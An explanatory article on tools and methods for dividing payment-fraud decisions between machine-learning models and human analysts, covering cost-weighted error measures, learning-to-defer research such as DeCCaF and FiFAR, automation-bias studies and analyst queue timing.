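# Tools for analysts who review machine-made fraud decisions, and their effect on decision quality

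## How fraud decisions are divided between models and people, and how their quality is measured

Payment fraud is the use of deceit to get money or goods through a payment system. For example, a thief might buy a phone with a stranger's card number, or a caller posing as bank staff might persuade a customer to move savings to an account that a criminal controls. Payment firms across the European Economic Area reported €4.2 billion of such fraud for 2024, about 0.002% of the total value of payments that year, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). Banks, payment firms, online shops and public agencies have to find a few fraudulent cases among so many honest ones that staff could not read them all.

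A machine-learning model, a program that has derived its rules from past cases marked as fraudulent or legitimate, gives each new case a risk score. Software decides the clear cases based on that score and sends some of the others to a person, usually called a fraud analyst. A case that a model or rule has flagged for the analyst is called an alert. The human share of the work is shrinking but still large, at least in online retail. In the survey behind the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), merchants said that people screened 21% of their orders on average, down from 25% in 2024, and declined 18% of the orders they screened. These are the merchants' own estimates, and they vary considerably. Members of the council, a trade association for fraud and payments staff, said that people screened only 8% of their orders.

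Software selects the cases analysts review, orders their queue, supplies the information on their screen and increasingly drafts their findings. Whether it leads to better decisions depends on which decisions people make and what counts as a good one.

### One order, from score to outcome

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) described a large online merchant's review process in detail and, in exchange, withheld the merchant's name. Four of the nine researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

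When a customer places a $100 order there, the merchant's model scores its fraud risk from 0 to 1000. The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The system automatically approves the order if it scores below 500, as 82.1% of orders do, and automatically declines it if it scores above 617, as 3.2% do. Scores in between form the review band, where an analyst decides. This band contains the remaining 14.7%, or about 34,000 of the 231,362 orders in the data, which cover eight weeks in the autumn of 2019. The merchant also has some hand-written rules that send orders to review even though their scores fall outside the band. Those orders make up 6.2% of the data.

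The merchant chooses the thresholds of 500 and 617 and can change them without changing the model. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* (2026), an article for engineers who build these systems, separates score, policy and action for this reason. The model estimates the risk, the policy sets the action for each level of risk, and the system approves the case, blocks it or sends it to review. A merchant short of analysts before Christmas can narrow the range of scores sent to review, and the system then automatically approves some orders in December that analysts would have reviewed in October at the same score.

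If our $100 order scores 560, it falls in the band. The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the type of browser and device, the rough location of the customer's internet connection, and the history of the card or account. The card may never have shipped to this address before, for example. The analyst can approve the order, decline it, or escalate it to a more senior analyst, who does further research or contacts the customer to ask whether they made the purchase. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right decision, but it takes far more time.

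It becomes clear only later, if at all, whether a decision was right. If an approved order was fraudulent, the cardholder usually notices the charge and disputes it. But when the analyst declines an order, the sale never happens, and in most cases nobody finds out whether the customer was honest. This asymmetry is known as the selective labels problem.

Among the orders in this merchant's review band, 15% were fraudulent. The share of fraudulent cases in a given set is called its base rate, and it varies widely between sets. Of all card payments with European cards in 2024, the EBA and ECB counted about 0.015% as fraudulent by number and 0.033% by value. The rate in the review band is about 1,000 times the European rate by number. The two sets differ in much besides the scoring, since one comes from a single online shop in 2019 and the other includes purchases in supermarkets and petrol stations,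 but the gap gives some idea of how far a model can concentrate fraud before a person sees it. Merchants in the Merchant Risk Council survey said that 3.5% of the orders they accepted turned out to be fraudulent, more than 200 times the European rate. Online orders do attract more fraud than purchases in shops, but a gap that wide is probably also due in part to how merchants define and estimate fraud.

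Even in the band, 85% of the orders are legitimate, so an analyst there spends most of the day reviewing honest customers' orders that resemble fraud.

### Four kinds of case

In the example, the analyst has to decide whether the person placing the order is entitled to use the card. Most of the evidence is in the order and the card's history, and the analyst can usually decide in a minute or so, before the goods ship. In other kinds of fraud case, analysts have a different question to answer and a different amount of time to answer it.

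In account-opening fraud, someone applies for a bank account or a loan under a stolen or invented identity. The analyst has to establish that the applicant exists and is the person named on the documents, without any past behaviour at the bank to compare with. The harm comes later, when the fraudster draws on the credit or uses the account to receive stolen money. The bank can therefore leave the application open while it asks for more proof, at the risk that an honest applicant goes elsewhere.

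Authorised scams differ from card fraud because the genuine customer makes the payment, having been deceived by a criminal about whom they are paying or why. The customer passes every identity check, but this doesn't show that the payment is safe. According to an opinion article in The Paypers, a trade publication, a model can rate how unusual a payment is but has little evidence of whether someone is coaching the payer by telephone at that moment. The article recommends calling the customer and listening for signs of a script, pressure or instructions to keep the matter secret. Transfers are fast and these calls take time, but British banks may hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, under rules explained in guidance from the FCA, the country's financial regulator.

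*UK Finance: fraud losses reach GBP 660 mln*, published by The Paypers, reports British banking industry figures for the first half of 2026. Unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment, accounted for 1.64 million cases and losses of £343.5 million, an average of about £210 per case. There were 138,345 authorised scams, with losses of £316 million, or about £2,280 each. A bank that gave both types of case the same amount of analysts' time would be dividing that time badly.

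Money-laundering alerts differ even more from the card example. The analyst looks at a pattern of transfers, often across several accounts and many months, and asks whether it has a lawful explanation. Often no victim has complained and much of the money has already moved, so a delay of minutes matters less than it does for a card order. Authorities such as TRACFIN, the French financial intelligence unit, also expect a reasoned report on a suspicious deposit or transfer, according to the review of fraud detection in banking in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues, 2021). The analyst therefore has to explain the grounds for a suspicion as well as judge it correctly.

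### Why models err, and which errors a person can correct

Even good fraud models make mistakes, partly because fraud is rare. At the European rate, 150 of every million card payments are fraudulent. A very good model might flag 90% of the frauds and only 1% of the legitimate payments. Out of a million payments, it would flag 135 frauds and about 10,000 legitimate payments, so only about one alert in 75 would be real. Rarity also makes training harder, because the model has few examples of fraud to learn from among many legitimate payments.

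Fraud methods also change. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues describe fraudsters who imitate good customers, probe the system for gaps and move on when a gap closes. A model recognises the methods in its training data, and without retraining its performance falls quickly as new ones appear. Payment fraud in Europe has recently shifted in this way on a large scale. When it published the joint report, the EBA (2025) said that strong customer authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on the customer's phone) still works against the frauds it was designed for, but that manipulation of the payer is increasing. Manipulation already accounts for more than half of the value of fraudulent credit transfers. British banks' figures show that authorised scams rose by 25% in a year, and The Paypers quotes the industry's view that better controls on older methods are pushing criminals towards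 these scams.

The data can also omit facts needed to tell whether a transaction is fraudulent. A parcel for a new address may be a wedding present. A large transfer to a stranger may be the deposit on a flat or the last instalment of a romance scam, and the two can look identical in the bank's records. The best argument for having a person in the process is that a person can call to find out more. That argument is weaker where the analyst works from the same fields as the model and has no time to look beyond them.

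The last difficulty is with the labels that mark past cases as fraudulent or legitimate, which a model learns from. Labels often arrive only after a customer complains or an investigation ends, so the training data lacks the newest frauds. Some labels are also wrong, because a fraud that nobody noticed stays in the records as a legitimate payment, and the model learns to approve similar frauds.

Analysts can correct errors only in the orders they review. Of 10,000 orders at the merchant above, the system approves 8,210, declines 320 and sends 1,470 to review, about 220 of which are fraudulent. If 1% of the automatically approved orders are also fraudulent (the true figure is not public), that adds 82 frauds that the analysts have no chance to stop. If a tenth of the automatic declines were honest customers, 32 people would lose their orders without anyone having looked, and no disputed charge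 would reveal the mistakes. The merchant's hand-written rules send some of these orders back to review, and a firm can have analysts check a sample of the rest afterwards. But giving analysts a better screen or assistant does not improve decisions on the 85% of orders that no analyst opens.

Analysts receive the orders in the band, where the model is least sure and its score is least helpful. A model that performs very well across all orders can therefore be nearly useless on the ones analysts review.

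### Two errors with unequal costs

An analyst who must approve or decline a case can make two kinds of error. Approving a fraudulent case is a missed fraud, or false negative, and declining a legitimate case is a wrongful decline, or false positive.

When a merchant misses a fraud, the cardholder gets the money back, the merchant loses the goods, and the card processor adds a surcharge. Amarasinghe and colleagues list two slower effects: criminals return to a lax shop and bring others, and card processors penalise merchants with high fraud rates. A wrongful decline costs the merchant less and is harder to detect. The customer may pay with another card, in which case the merchant loses nothing, or may leave and never return. Merchants can do little more than guess how often wrongful declines happen. In the Merchant Risk Council survey, about two-thirds of merchants put their rate somewhere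 between 2% and 10%.

The usual measures of decision quality don't account for the different costs of errors. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, and it treats a missed fraud and a declined legitimate transaction as equal errors. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues give the standard warning that if 3% of transactions are fraudulent, a program that calls every one of them legitimate is 97% accurate but catches no fraud. Two other measures separate the two kinds of error. Recall is the share of frauds that the analyst catches, and precision is the share of declined cases that were fraudulent. Neither accounts for the amount of money involved, so a missed fraud of $20 counts as much as one of $2,000.

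### Percent dollar regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues built a monetary measure for the merchant called percent dollar regret. It is the share of attainable revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions, weighted by the value of each order and the type of error. Attainable revenue is what the merchant would have earned if every decision had been right.

The calculation applies four weights to the value of the order. The future value of a customer, λ, is 3, so someone who spends $100 today will bring in another $300 over the years. A wrongful decline has a 0.5 chance of losing the sale (β) and a 0.1 chance of losing the customer for good (δ). The cost of a missed fraud, α, is 3 times the value of the order. The paper prints α as −3 because it is a loss, but the formula below adds up losses, so it uses 3.

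| Decision | Value to the merchant per dollar ordered | Loss against the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate order, approved | 1 + λ = 4 | 0 |
| Legitimate order, declined | (1 − β) + (1 − δ)λ = 3.2 | β + δλ = 0.8 |
| Fraudulent order, declined | 0 | 0 |
| Fraudulent order, approved | −α = −3 | α = 3 |

With v for the value of an order in dollars, the formula is:

percent dollar regret = (sum of αv over all missed frauds + sum of (β + δλ)v over all wrongful declines) ÷ (sum of (1 + λ)v over all legitimate orders)

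For example, an analyst might review 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, which is the fraud rate in the review band. The 85 legitimate orders could bring in 85 × $100 × 4 = $34,000. If the analyst misses 8 of the frauds and wrongly declines 10 legitimate orders, the missed frauds cost 8 × $100 × 3 = $2,400 and the wrongful declines cost 10 × $100 × 0.8 = $800. The percent dollar regret is the total loss of $3,200 divided by $34,000, or 9.4%. In the experiment, the merchant's own analysts scored between 8.9% and 11.6%, depending on what their screens showed.

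This analyst got 82 of the 100 orders right. Someone who approved every order unread would be more accurate, with 85 right, but the 15 missed frauds would cost $4,500, or 13.2% of attainable revenue. Declining every order would cost even more, at 20%.

Accuracy is also a misleading measure of improvement. If a new tool helps the analyst avoid 6 of the 10 wrongful declines, accuracy rises from 82% to 88% and regret falls by 1.4 percentage points. If the tool instead helps the analyst catch 6 more frauds, accuracy rises by the same amount but regret falls by 5.3 points. Accuracy stays at 82% if one of the 8 missed frauds turns out to have been an order for $1,000, but regret rises from 9.4% to 17.4%. If a vendor reports only that a tool raised analysts' accuracy by six points, a merchant can't tell which errors it prevented or how much it reduced regret.

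The weights also imply a rule for the analyst when escalation is not an option. If an order has probability p of being fraudulent, the expected loss per dollar is 3p for approving it and 0.8(1 − p) for declining it. These are equal when p is about 21%, so the analyst should decline orders above that and approve orders below it. Since only 15% of orders in the band are fraudulent, an analyst who finds nothing of interest in an order should approve it. A good analyst will also decline many orders that are probably legitimate, such as those with a 30% chance of fraud.

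Most of the weights are informed guesses. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and longer version of the paper, explains where each one comes from. The future value of a customer is partly based on data. Customers came back 2.3 times in a year on average, and the researchers extended that figure to cover several years. The weight on missed fraud and the chance of losing a customer came from conversations with the analysts. The researchers had no information about the chance of losing the sale, so they treated losing it and keeping it as equally likely.

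They then recalculated the results over a range of values for each weight, and the comparisons between screens came out the same way every time. This supports the experiment's comparisons, but the weights can still change an analyst's decision on an individual order. At one extreme of the range they tried (missed fraud at 6, a 30% chance of losing the sale, no risk to the customer relationship), the analyst should decline any order with more than about a 5% chance of fraud. At the other extreme (missed fraud at 1, a 60% chance of losing the sale, a 20% chance of losing a customer worth five times the order), the threshold is about 62%. Two merchants could set these weights in good faith and give their analysts opposite instructions for most of the band.

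The measure is also specific to merchants because it counts only the firm's losses, and in other kinds of fraud someone else may bear the loss. According to the EBA and ECB, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for card payments. A bank that used the merchant's formula with only its own losses would therefore assign a low cost to missed scams. The lost-sale term does not apply to a public agency, since a claimant who is wrongly refused a benefit cannot go elsewhere. Banks and agencies can still weight each error by its cost, but someone has to decide whose costs to include.

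### Time, escalation and agreement

Analysts can lower their percent dollar regret by escalating more orders. The researchers assume that a senior analyst always reaches the right answer, so an analyst who escalated all 100 orders would have a regret of zero. But each escalation adds 10 minutes to the decision time, so 100 of them would add nearly 17 hours. A fair comparison of tools therefore needs to include decision time and the escalation rate as well as regret.

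Decision time matters to the firm because analysts are expensive and alerts keep arriving. The merchant's analysts said in interviews that they tried to be both quick and right, but that managers decided how to balance the two. That balance changes with the client and the season, and Amarasinghe and colleagues report that Black Friday has its own standards. A tool that saves 20 seconds a case may therefore be worth much more in November than in February. The three analysts in the study varied widely in how long they took, but their percent dollar regret did not differ significantly, so a slower analyst is not necessarily a more careful one.

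The escalation rate is harder to interpret. In the experiment, between 1% and 6% of orders went to a senior analyst. If the rate falls after a new tool is introduced, analysts may now have the evidence to decide for themselves, or the tool may have made them overconfident. Only the error rate on the cases they stopped escalating can distinguish these explanations.

Agreement between analysts is some evidence of whether their decisions are right, and a firm can measure it without knowing which cases were fraudulent, which it may learn late or never. The firm gives the same cases to two analysts, who work separately, and counts how often they make the same decision. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* lists rising disagreement and growing queues among the early signs that a system is degrading. The raw percentage overstates how consistent analysts are, because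 some agreement happens by chance. If two analysts each approve 80% of orders at random, they will still agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two analysts with these approval rates agree on 84% of orders, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

Two analysts can also agree closely because both follow the model's score, in which case they will agree even on the cases the model got wrong.

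## Choosing which cases go to a person, and to which person

The online merchant's review band doesn't account for whether an analyst would judge a given order better than the model, or which analyst would judge it best. Researchers have proposed methods that estimate both and assign each case accordingly.

### Sending the cases the model is least sure of

A review band is a form of uncertainty-based rejection, the oldest and simplest way to divide cases between a model and people. If the model gives a case a probability p of being fraudulent, its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. The system decides the cases where confidence is high and "rejects" the others, passing them to a person. The rule needs no data on how good the analysts are.

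An online fact-checking experiment supports this rule. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) gave participants a model's predictions and worked out that the best policy was to automate the claims on which the model was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the model's prediction. Participants put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, which makes it less useful to ask them about such claims.

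The uncertainty rule can work poorly when a case that is hard for the model is also hard for the analyst. Suppose an analyst has time for only one of two cases, and the model decides the other. On a large transfer to a stranger, the model has a 55% chance of being right, and the analyst, working from the same bank records, has a 56% chance. On a card order with a strange delivery address, the model has a 75% chance, and the analyst, who recognises the address as a parcel-forwarding depot, has a 95% chance. The uncertainty rule sends the analyst the transfer because the model is less sure of it, for an expected 1.31 correct decisions out of two (0.56 + 0.75). Sending the card order instead would give 1.50 (0.55 + 0.95).

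### Learning to defer

Madras and others made this objection in 2018 when they introduced learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to leave to a model and which to give to a person, from estimates of who is likelier to be right. With one analyst, the rule is to defer a case x when

P(analyst is right | x) ≥ max(p, 1 − p).

With several analysts, the system makes this estimate for each of them and gives the case to whoever has the highest chance, model included.

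In the original method, a single training process produces both the model and the deferral rule, and the model's mistakes count only on the cases it keeps. The model therefore specialises in those cases and learns little about the rest. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explains why this suits fraud review badly. Analysts often use the model's score as evidence, and a specialised model's score would be worthless on the cases they receive. If analysts were off sick, the model would also have to decide cases it had never learned to handle.

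The standard methods for teams also need every analyst's decision on every training case, but a firm normally pays for only one decision per alert. If all n members of a team reviewed every alert, the team could handle only 1/n as many. The rule also considers each case separately, so an analyst who was better than everyone else on every case would receive all of them, regardless of workload.

### How DeCCaF assigns a batch of alerts

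*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to avoid these problems, called the "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework" (DeCCaF). Seven of the eight authors worked at Feedzai, the fraud-software vendor whose staff also took part in the merchant study.

DeCCaF starts with a classifier trained on past alerts and their true outcomes. Because errors have unequal costs, training gives each fraudulent case a weight of 1 and each legitimate case a weight of λ, the cost of a wrongful decline divided by the cost of a missed fraud. The classifier's output is then a cost-weighted probability:

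p ÷ (p + λ(1 − p)).

If λ is 0.057, a missed fraud counts about 18 times as much as a wrongful decline. A case with a 10% chance of fraud gets a weighted probability of 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.057 × 0.90), or 66%, so the classifier declines it even though it is probably legitimate.

The next component estimates each analyst's chance of being right. It is a single model for the whole team that takes the case details and the analyst's identity as inputs. For each past alert, training requires only the decision of the one analyst who reviewed it and whether that decision was correct. Pooling the team's decisions helps when each analyst has a short record, because the model can learn patterns common to all nine analysts once instead of separately for each. Training applies the same cost weights, so an analyst who misses frauds gets a lower estimate than one who makes the same number of wrongful declines.

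An optimiser then takes a whole batch of alerts, such as a day's work, and chooses the set of assignments with the highest total:

maximise Σᵢ Σₐ P(correct | xᵢ, a) · Aᵢₐ

Here Aᵢₐ is 1 if alert i gets assignment a and 0 otherwise. An alert can be approved automatically, declined automatically or sent to one of the analysts. Each alert must get exactly one assignment, and each analyst must receive the number of alerts set by their capacity for that batch. (The paper's formula shows a minimum, but its text describes a maximum, and a minimum would pick the worst assignments.) Capacity is used only at this stage, so a firm can change it daily without retraining anything. On the researchers' machine, running the optimiser for more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

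The cost weighting is exact for choosing who should decide a single alert, but only approximate for choosing which alerts should go to an analyst when analysts are scarce. With λ at 0.057, a wrong decision on a case with a 50% chance of fraud has an expected cost 0.53 times that of a missed fraud, compared with 0.07 times for a case with a 1% chance. Yet the optimiser counts a ten-point gain in the weighted chance of being right equally for both cases.

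### An example with three alerts

Suppose that three alerts arrive and that each of two analysts has time for one. To keep the arithmetic simple, all errors cost the same. The estimated chances of a correct decision are:

| | Model | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Alert 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Alert 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Analyst A is the best choice for every alert but can take only one. A system that assigns alerts in order of arrival gives alert 1 to A. The model is then the best remaining choice for alerts 2 and 3, so B gets none. The expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.70 + 0.85 = 2.50.

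Global assignment sends alert 1 to B, alert 2 to A and alert 3 to the model, for a total of 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 2.65. It loses five points on alert 1, where B is nearly as good as A, but gains 20 on alert 2, where only A performs well.

The uncertainty rule would send alerts 1 and 2 to people, because the model is least certain about them. If the firm assigned those two alerts to analysts at random, it would get the best assignment (2.65) half the time and a worse one (2.40) the other half. The average, 2.525, is slightly better than the result of assigning alerts in order of arrival, even though that method uses all the estimates and random assignment uses none of the estimates for the analysts.

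The advantage of global assignment depends on accurate estimates. If B's real chance on alert 1 were 0.75 instead of 0.90, the "best" assignment would yield 2.50, the same as order of arrival.

### The test with nine synthetic analysts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank-account applications, generated from anonymised real ones. Fraudulent applications make up 1.1% of the dataset. A separate model raised the alerts, and the researchers set it to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. They tested each setting with three cost ratios, making six scenarios. A missed fraud costs about 88, 18 or 3.5 times as much as a wrongful decline. The lowest ratio is close to the online merchant's, which works out at 3.75.

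No large public dataset records the decisions of several real fraud analysts, so the researchers simulated a team of nine. *PixSim*, a simulator of instant-payment fraud, has the same difficulty: *PixSim* (2026) uses assumed figures for how often analysts catch each type of fraud. For DeCCaF, each simulated analyst starts from the true answer and gets it wrong with a probability that depends on the application:

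P(declines a legitimate application) = σ(β₀ − αz)

P(approves a fraudulent application) = σ(β₁ + αz)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The quantity z is a weighted sum of the application's details and the alert model's score, with different weights for each analyst. The two β values set the analyst's overall error rates, and α sets how much those rates vary from case to case. Because z has opposite signs in the two formulas, anything that makes an analyst more likely to decline causes more wrongful declines and fewer missed frauds. Most details have a 30% chance of affecting a given analyst, but the researchers made all nine analysts lean towards the model's score and wrongly decline older applicants more often.

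They also set the analysts' average costs around the classifier's own. By design, then, the team was roughly as good as the classifier but had different strengths and weaknesses. These conditions favour a method that matches cases to people.

The simulated firm first gave alerts to analysts at random, which produced about 2,900 decisions for each analyst. DeCCaF learned from these decisions and then assigned later alerts. The nine analysts and the classifier each had to take about a tenth of the alerts, so the analysts decided about nine-tenths of them whichever method assigned them. The test therefore measures how well DeCCaF matches alerts to analysts, but not whether it could save their time.

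The main method for comparison was one-versus-all, which trains a separate model for each analyst and gives each alert to the highest-scoring analyst with capacity left. The table shows the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a missed fraud, in wrongful declines | Random assignment | One-versus-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
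| 5% | 88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The paper reports that DeCCaF reduces misclassification cost by 8.4% on average, which best matches the comparison with one-versus-all. Across the scenarios, the reduction ranges from about 6% to 15% compared with one-versus-all and from about 1% to 19% compared with random assignment. In the third row, DeCCaF saves the equivalent of two missed frauds per 100 alerts compared with random assignment.

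The result for the scenario in the first row was inconclusive. The researchers ran each scenario 25 times with different past assignments and capacities, and in this one DeCCaF beat random assignment in 14 runs and one-versus-all in 13. In both scenarios with the highest cost ratio, the estimates of a typical analyst's accuracy tended to rank the alerts that the analyst would get wrong above those the analyst would get right. DeCCaF still cut costs by 15% in one of these two scenarios. That saving may have come from choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier, which the researchers note is another way a system can gain.

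They conclude that modelling the team jointly has benefits. But DeCCaF differs from one-versus-all both in using one model for the whole team and in assigning the whole batch at once. As the example above shows, batch assignment can help even when both methods have identical estimates, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the joint model.

### A larger team, and a win for the simple rule

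This kind of method did worse in an earlier test on the same bank-account data. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) published a dataset with the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts, built with much the same error formulas. The analysts belong to four groups. Standard analysts respond to the model's score and an average of about twelve details of the application. Of the three other groups, one follows the score much more closely, one considers fewer details, and one is more prone to decline older applicants wrongly.

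The researchers compared three ways of assigning cases, varying the batch size, the share of cases that people could take, each analyst's capacity and the number of analysts absent. The simple method ranked a batch by the model's score, declined the top 5%, gave the next cases to analysts at random until they had no capacity left, and approved the rest. The other two methods estimated what each analyst's errors would cost on each case. One then assigned cases one by one, and the other optimised assignments across the whole batch.

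With all four groups in the team, the simple rule performed best in all 16 combinations of settings. Its errors were equivalent to 746 to 768 missed frauds, compared with 765 to 790 for the methods that modelled the analysts and 918 for the model alone. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few fraudulent cases to show which analysts would miss them. Batch optimisation did worse than the simple rule when the whole team was standard, but beat it by up to 5% when the whole team came from one of the three non-standard groups, perhaps because those analysts were easier to predict.

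The later DeCCaF test doesn't overturn this result, because it did not include a method that left the classifier with the alerts where it made its most confident predictions. Its random baseline also chose the classifier's tenth of the alerts at random. Neither test shows whether DeCCaF would improve on a review band that a firm already uses.

### Where real analysts differ from simulated ones

In both tests, an analyst's chance of error depends only on information that the assignment system also has. A real analyst's accuracy also depends on things outside the record, such as whether the customer answers the phone, and it can depend on how the case reaches the analyst. Simulations of deferral usually assume that people decide a deferred case as they would without a model, but two experiments contradict this.

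In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. On the conditions that the model tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the wrong predictions. Accuracy partly recovered when the system withheld its prediction and showed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. But clinicians were then significantly more likely than without AI to leave patients untreated who needed treatment. The equivalent error in fraud review is a missed fraud, which is usually the more expensive kind of error. Clinicians reading written cases may not behave like fraud analysts, but the result makes it risky to assume that a deferral message has no effect.

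Telling people that the model deferred a case can also help them judge it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), participants looked for animals in 80 wildlife-camera photographs that a model had deferred. They did better when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. This seems to conflict with the fact-checking experiment, where the best policy showed people the prediction. One likely reason is that Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which made its predictions no better than chance. Both results suggest that an estimate of an analyst's accuracy from decisions made with one screen may not hold after the firm changes what the screen shows.

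Analysts' past cases also may not show how well they would handle other kinds of case. In the DeCCaF test, the simulated firm had assigned past alerts at random, but a real firm may give its hardest alerts to its most experienced people. Suppose a senior analyst gets 80% of hard alerts right and a junior analyst gets 90% of easy ones right. If the records show which alerts were hard, a model can account for the difference in difficulty, but it still has no evidence of how the junior analyst would do on a hard alert. Leitão and colleagues warn that estimates from such data may not generalise. The records also have to show whether each past decision was right, but they rarely do for declined cases, because of selective labels.

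Deferral makes past assignments even less random, since the system is next trained on the alerts it assigned to each analyst. Alves and colleagues point out that it could also harm good analysts' careers, because if the system gives the best analyst the hardest cases, that analyst's measured accuracy falls. They propose occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen alerts, both to compare analysts fairly and to retrain the system. Some of those alerts would go to less suitable analysts.

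An analyst's accuracy also changes as they learn new fraud patterns or tire during a shift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, built a deferral system that uses how far into a session a person is and whether their recent decisions were right. In an image-classification test with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators, the system raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. Gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, but there were only 200 answers per annotator, so the smallest of the three gains could be due to chance.

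Most of the improvement came from the typical pattern of a session. Withholding all feedback on whether decisions were right made the result at most 0.36 points worse, which is encouraging for fraud review, where that feedback comes late or never. The typical pattern would help less when an analyst departs from it, for instance after a new kind of scam appears, because only feedback can then reveal the change.

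Other recent methods address parts of the same problem, but none of the studies involved fraud analysts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) presents a system that learns from delayed feedback on the cases it deferred. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows for people whose skills and availability change over time, and tests this on synthetic data. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a way to estimate a new staff member's strengths from a handful of decisions, tested on image benchmarks with ten synthetic experts.

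### Requiring evidence before automating

A firm can also choose which cases go to people without modelling its analysts. In the method Deng (2026) proposes in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, analysts review every range of scores until recent evidence shows that automatic decisions in that range are safe enough. The firm has people check a random sample of cases, including some that the system would otherwise decide alone, and waits for the true outcomes. It uses those outcomes to calculate the highest error rate consistent with the sample, then adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. The system may automate a range only if the total is below a limit the firm set in advance.

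Even in a low-risk range, a firm would need to check about 300 automatically approved cases and find no fraud to be 95% confident that at most 1% of such cases are fraudulent (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). The full method needs more cases because it allows for evidence going out of date and for testing many ranges repeatedly.

The method automated 67% to 84% of cases on three public fraud datasets, using simulated checks and assuming that error rates did not change over time. Analysts' total workload, including the checks, was 24% to 46%. Too few checks delay automation, and too many use up the time it was meant to save. Deng also proves that past checks, however many, cannot guarantee the current error rate without some assumption about how fast fraud changes. The firm has to choose that assumption, and if it underestimates the change, the system may automate decisions that are no longer safe to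 automate.

### Evidence from working teams

There appears to be no published trial of learning to defer with a working fraud team. The closest evidence is a month of field data in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), on a system that finds money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Three full-time analysts reviewed the system's alerts, which proved correct more often than alerts from the existing rules. The study compared ways of choosing which alerts reach the team, but did not test which analyst should review each one.

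Case selection can turn out differently with real staff than with the simulated analysts used to test DeCCaF and FiFAR, who decide every case they receive. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports a field experiment in Senegal in which tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The inspectors did not carry out every audit, and those chosen by the algorithm were 18 percentage points less likely to take place. The algorithm's audits also detected 89% less evasion according to the working paper, though another version of the study gives a smaller gap. The algorithm was simple and had poor data, so a modern fraud model might well choose better.

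## Queues, deadlines and the limits of analysts' time

The Senegalese inspectors left some of their audits undone. Fraud analysts likewise leave alerts unread when more arrive than they have time for, and the firm's software then approves or refuses the payment by default.

### How a queue runs out of time

Suppose a bank gets 60 alerts an hour between 8:00 and 20:00 and 20 an hour overnight, and an analyst needs six minutes for each. Five analysts on duty around the clock can review 50 alerts an hour, or 1,200 a day, which is more than the 960 that arrive. But during the day the queue grows by 10 alerts an hour. An alert that arrives at 10:00 has 20 others ahead of it and waits 24 minutes before anyone opens it. If the bank can hold a payment for only 30 minutes, the analyst finishes that review just in time but misses the deadline for alerts that arrive later in the day.

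The damage then depends on which alerts the analysts take. If they skip alerts they can no longer finish before the deadline, about 10 expire each hour, or about 100 by evening. If they keep taking the oldest alert first, nearly every review ends after the deadline, so five analysts can work all afternoon without stopping a payment. At night, an average of three of the five are idle.

The bank can fix this without hiring anyone if it schedules seven analysts by day and three at night. They would work the same 120 hours in total and could review 70 alerts an hour by day and 30 at night, enough for both periods.

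### The hold window on Pix

Pix, the instant-payment system run by Brazil's central bank, sets deadlines of this kind. An ordinary transfer settles in seconds. If the payer's bank suspects fraud, Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual de Tempos do Pix* gives it a hold window of up to 30 minutes to authorise the payment between 8:00 and 20:00 on business days, and up to 60 minutes at other times. The bank must tell the payer about the suspicion and offer the option of cancelling. According to *PixSim*, a payment still undecided when the window closes settles by default.

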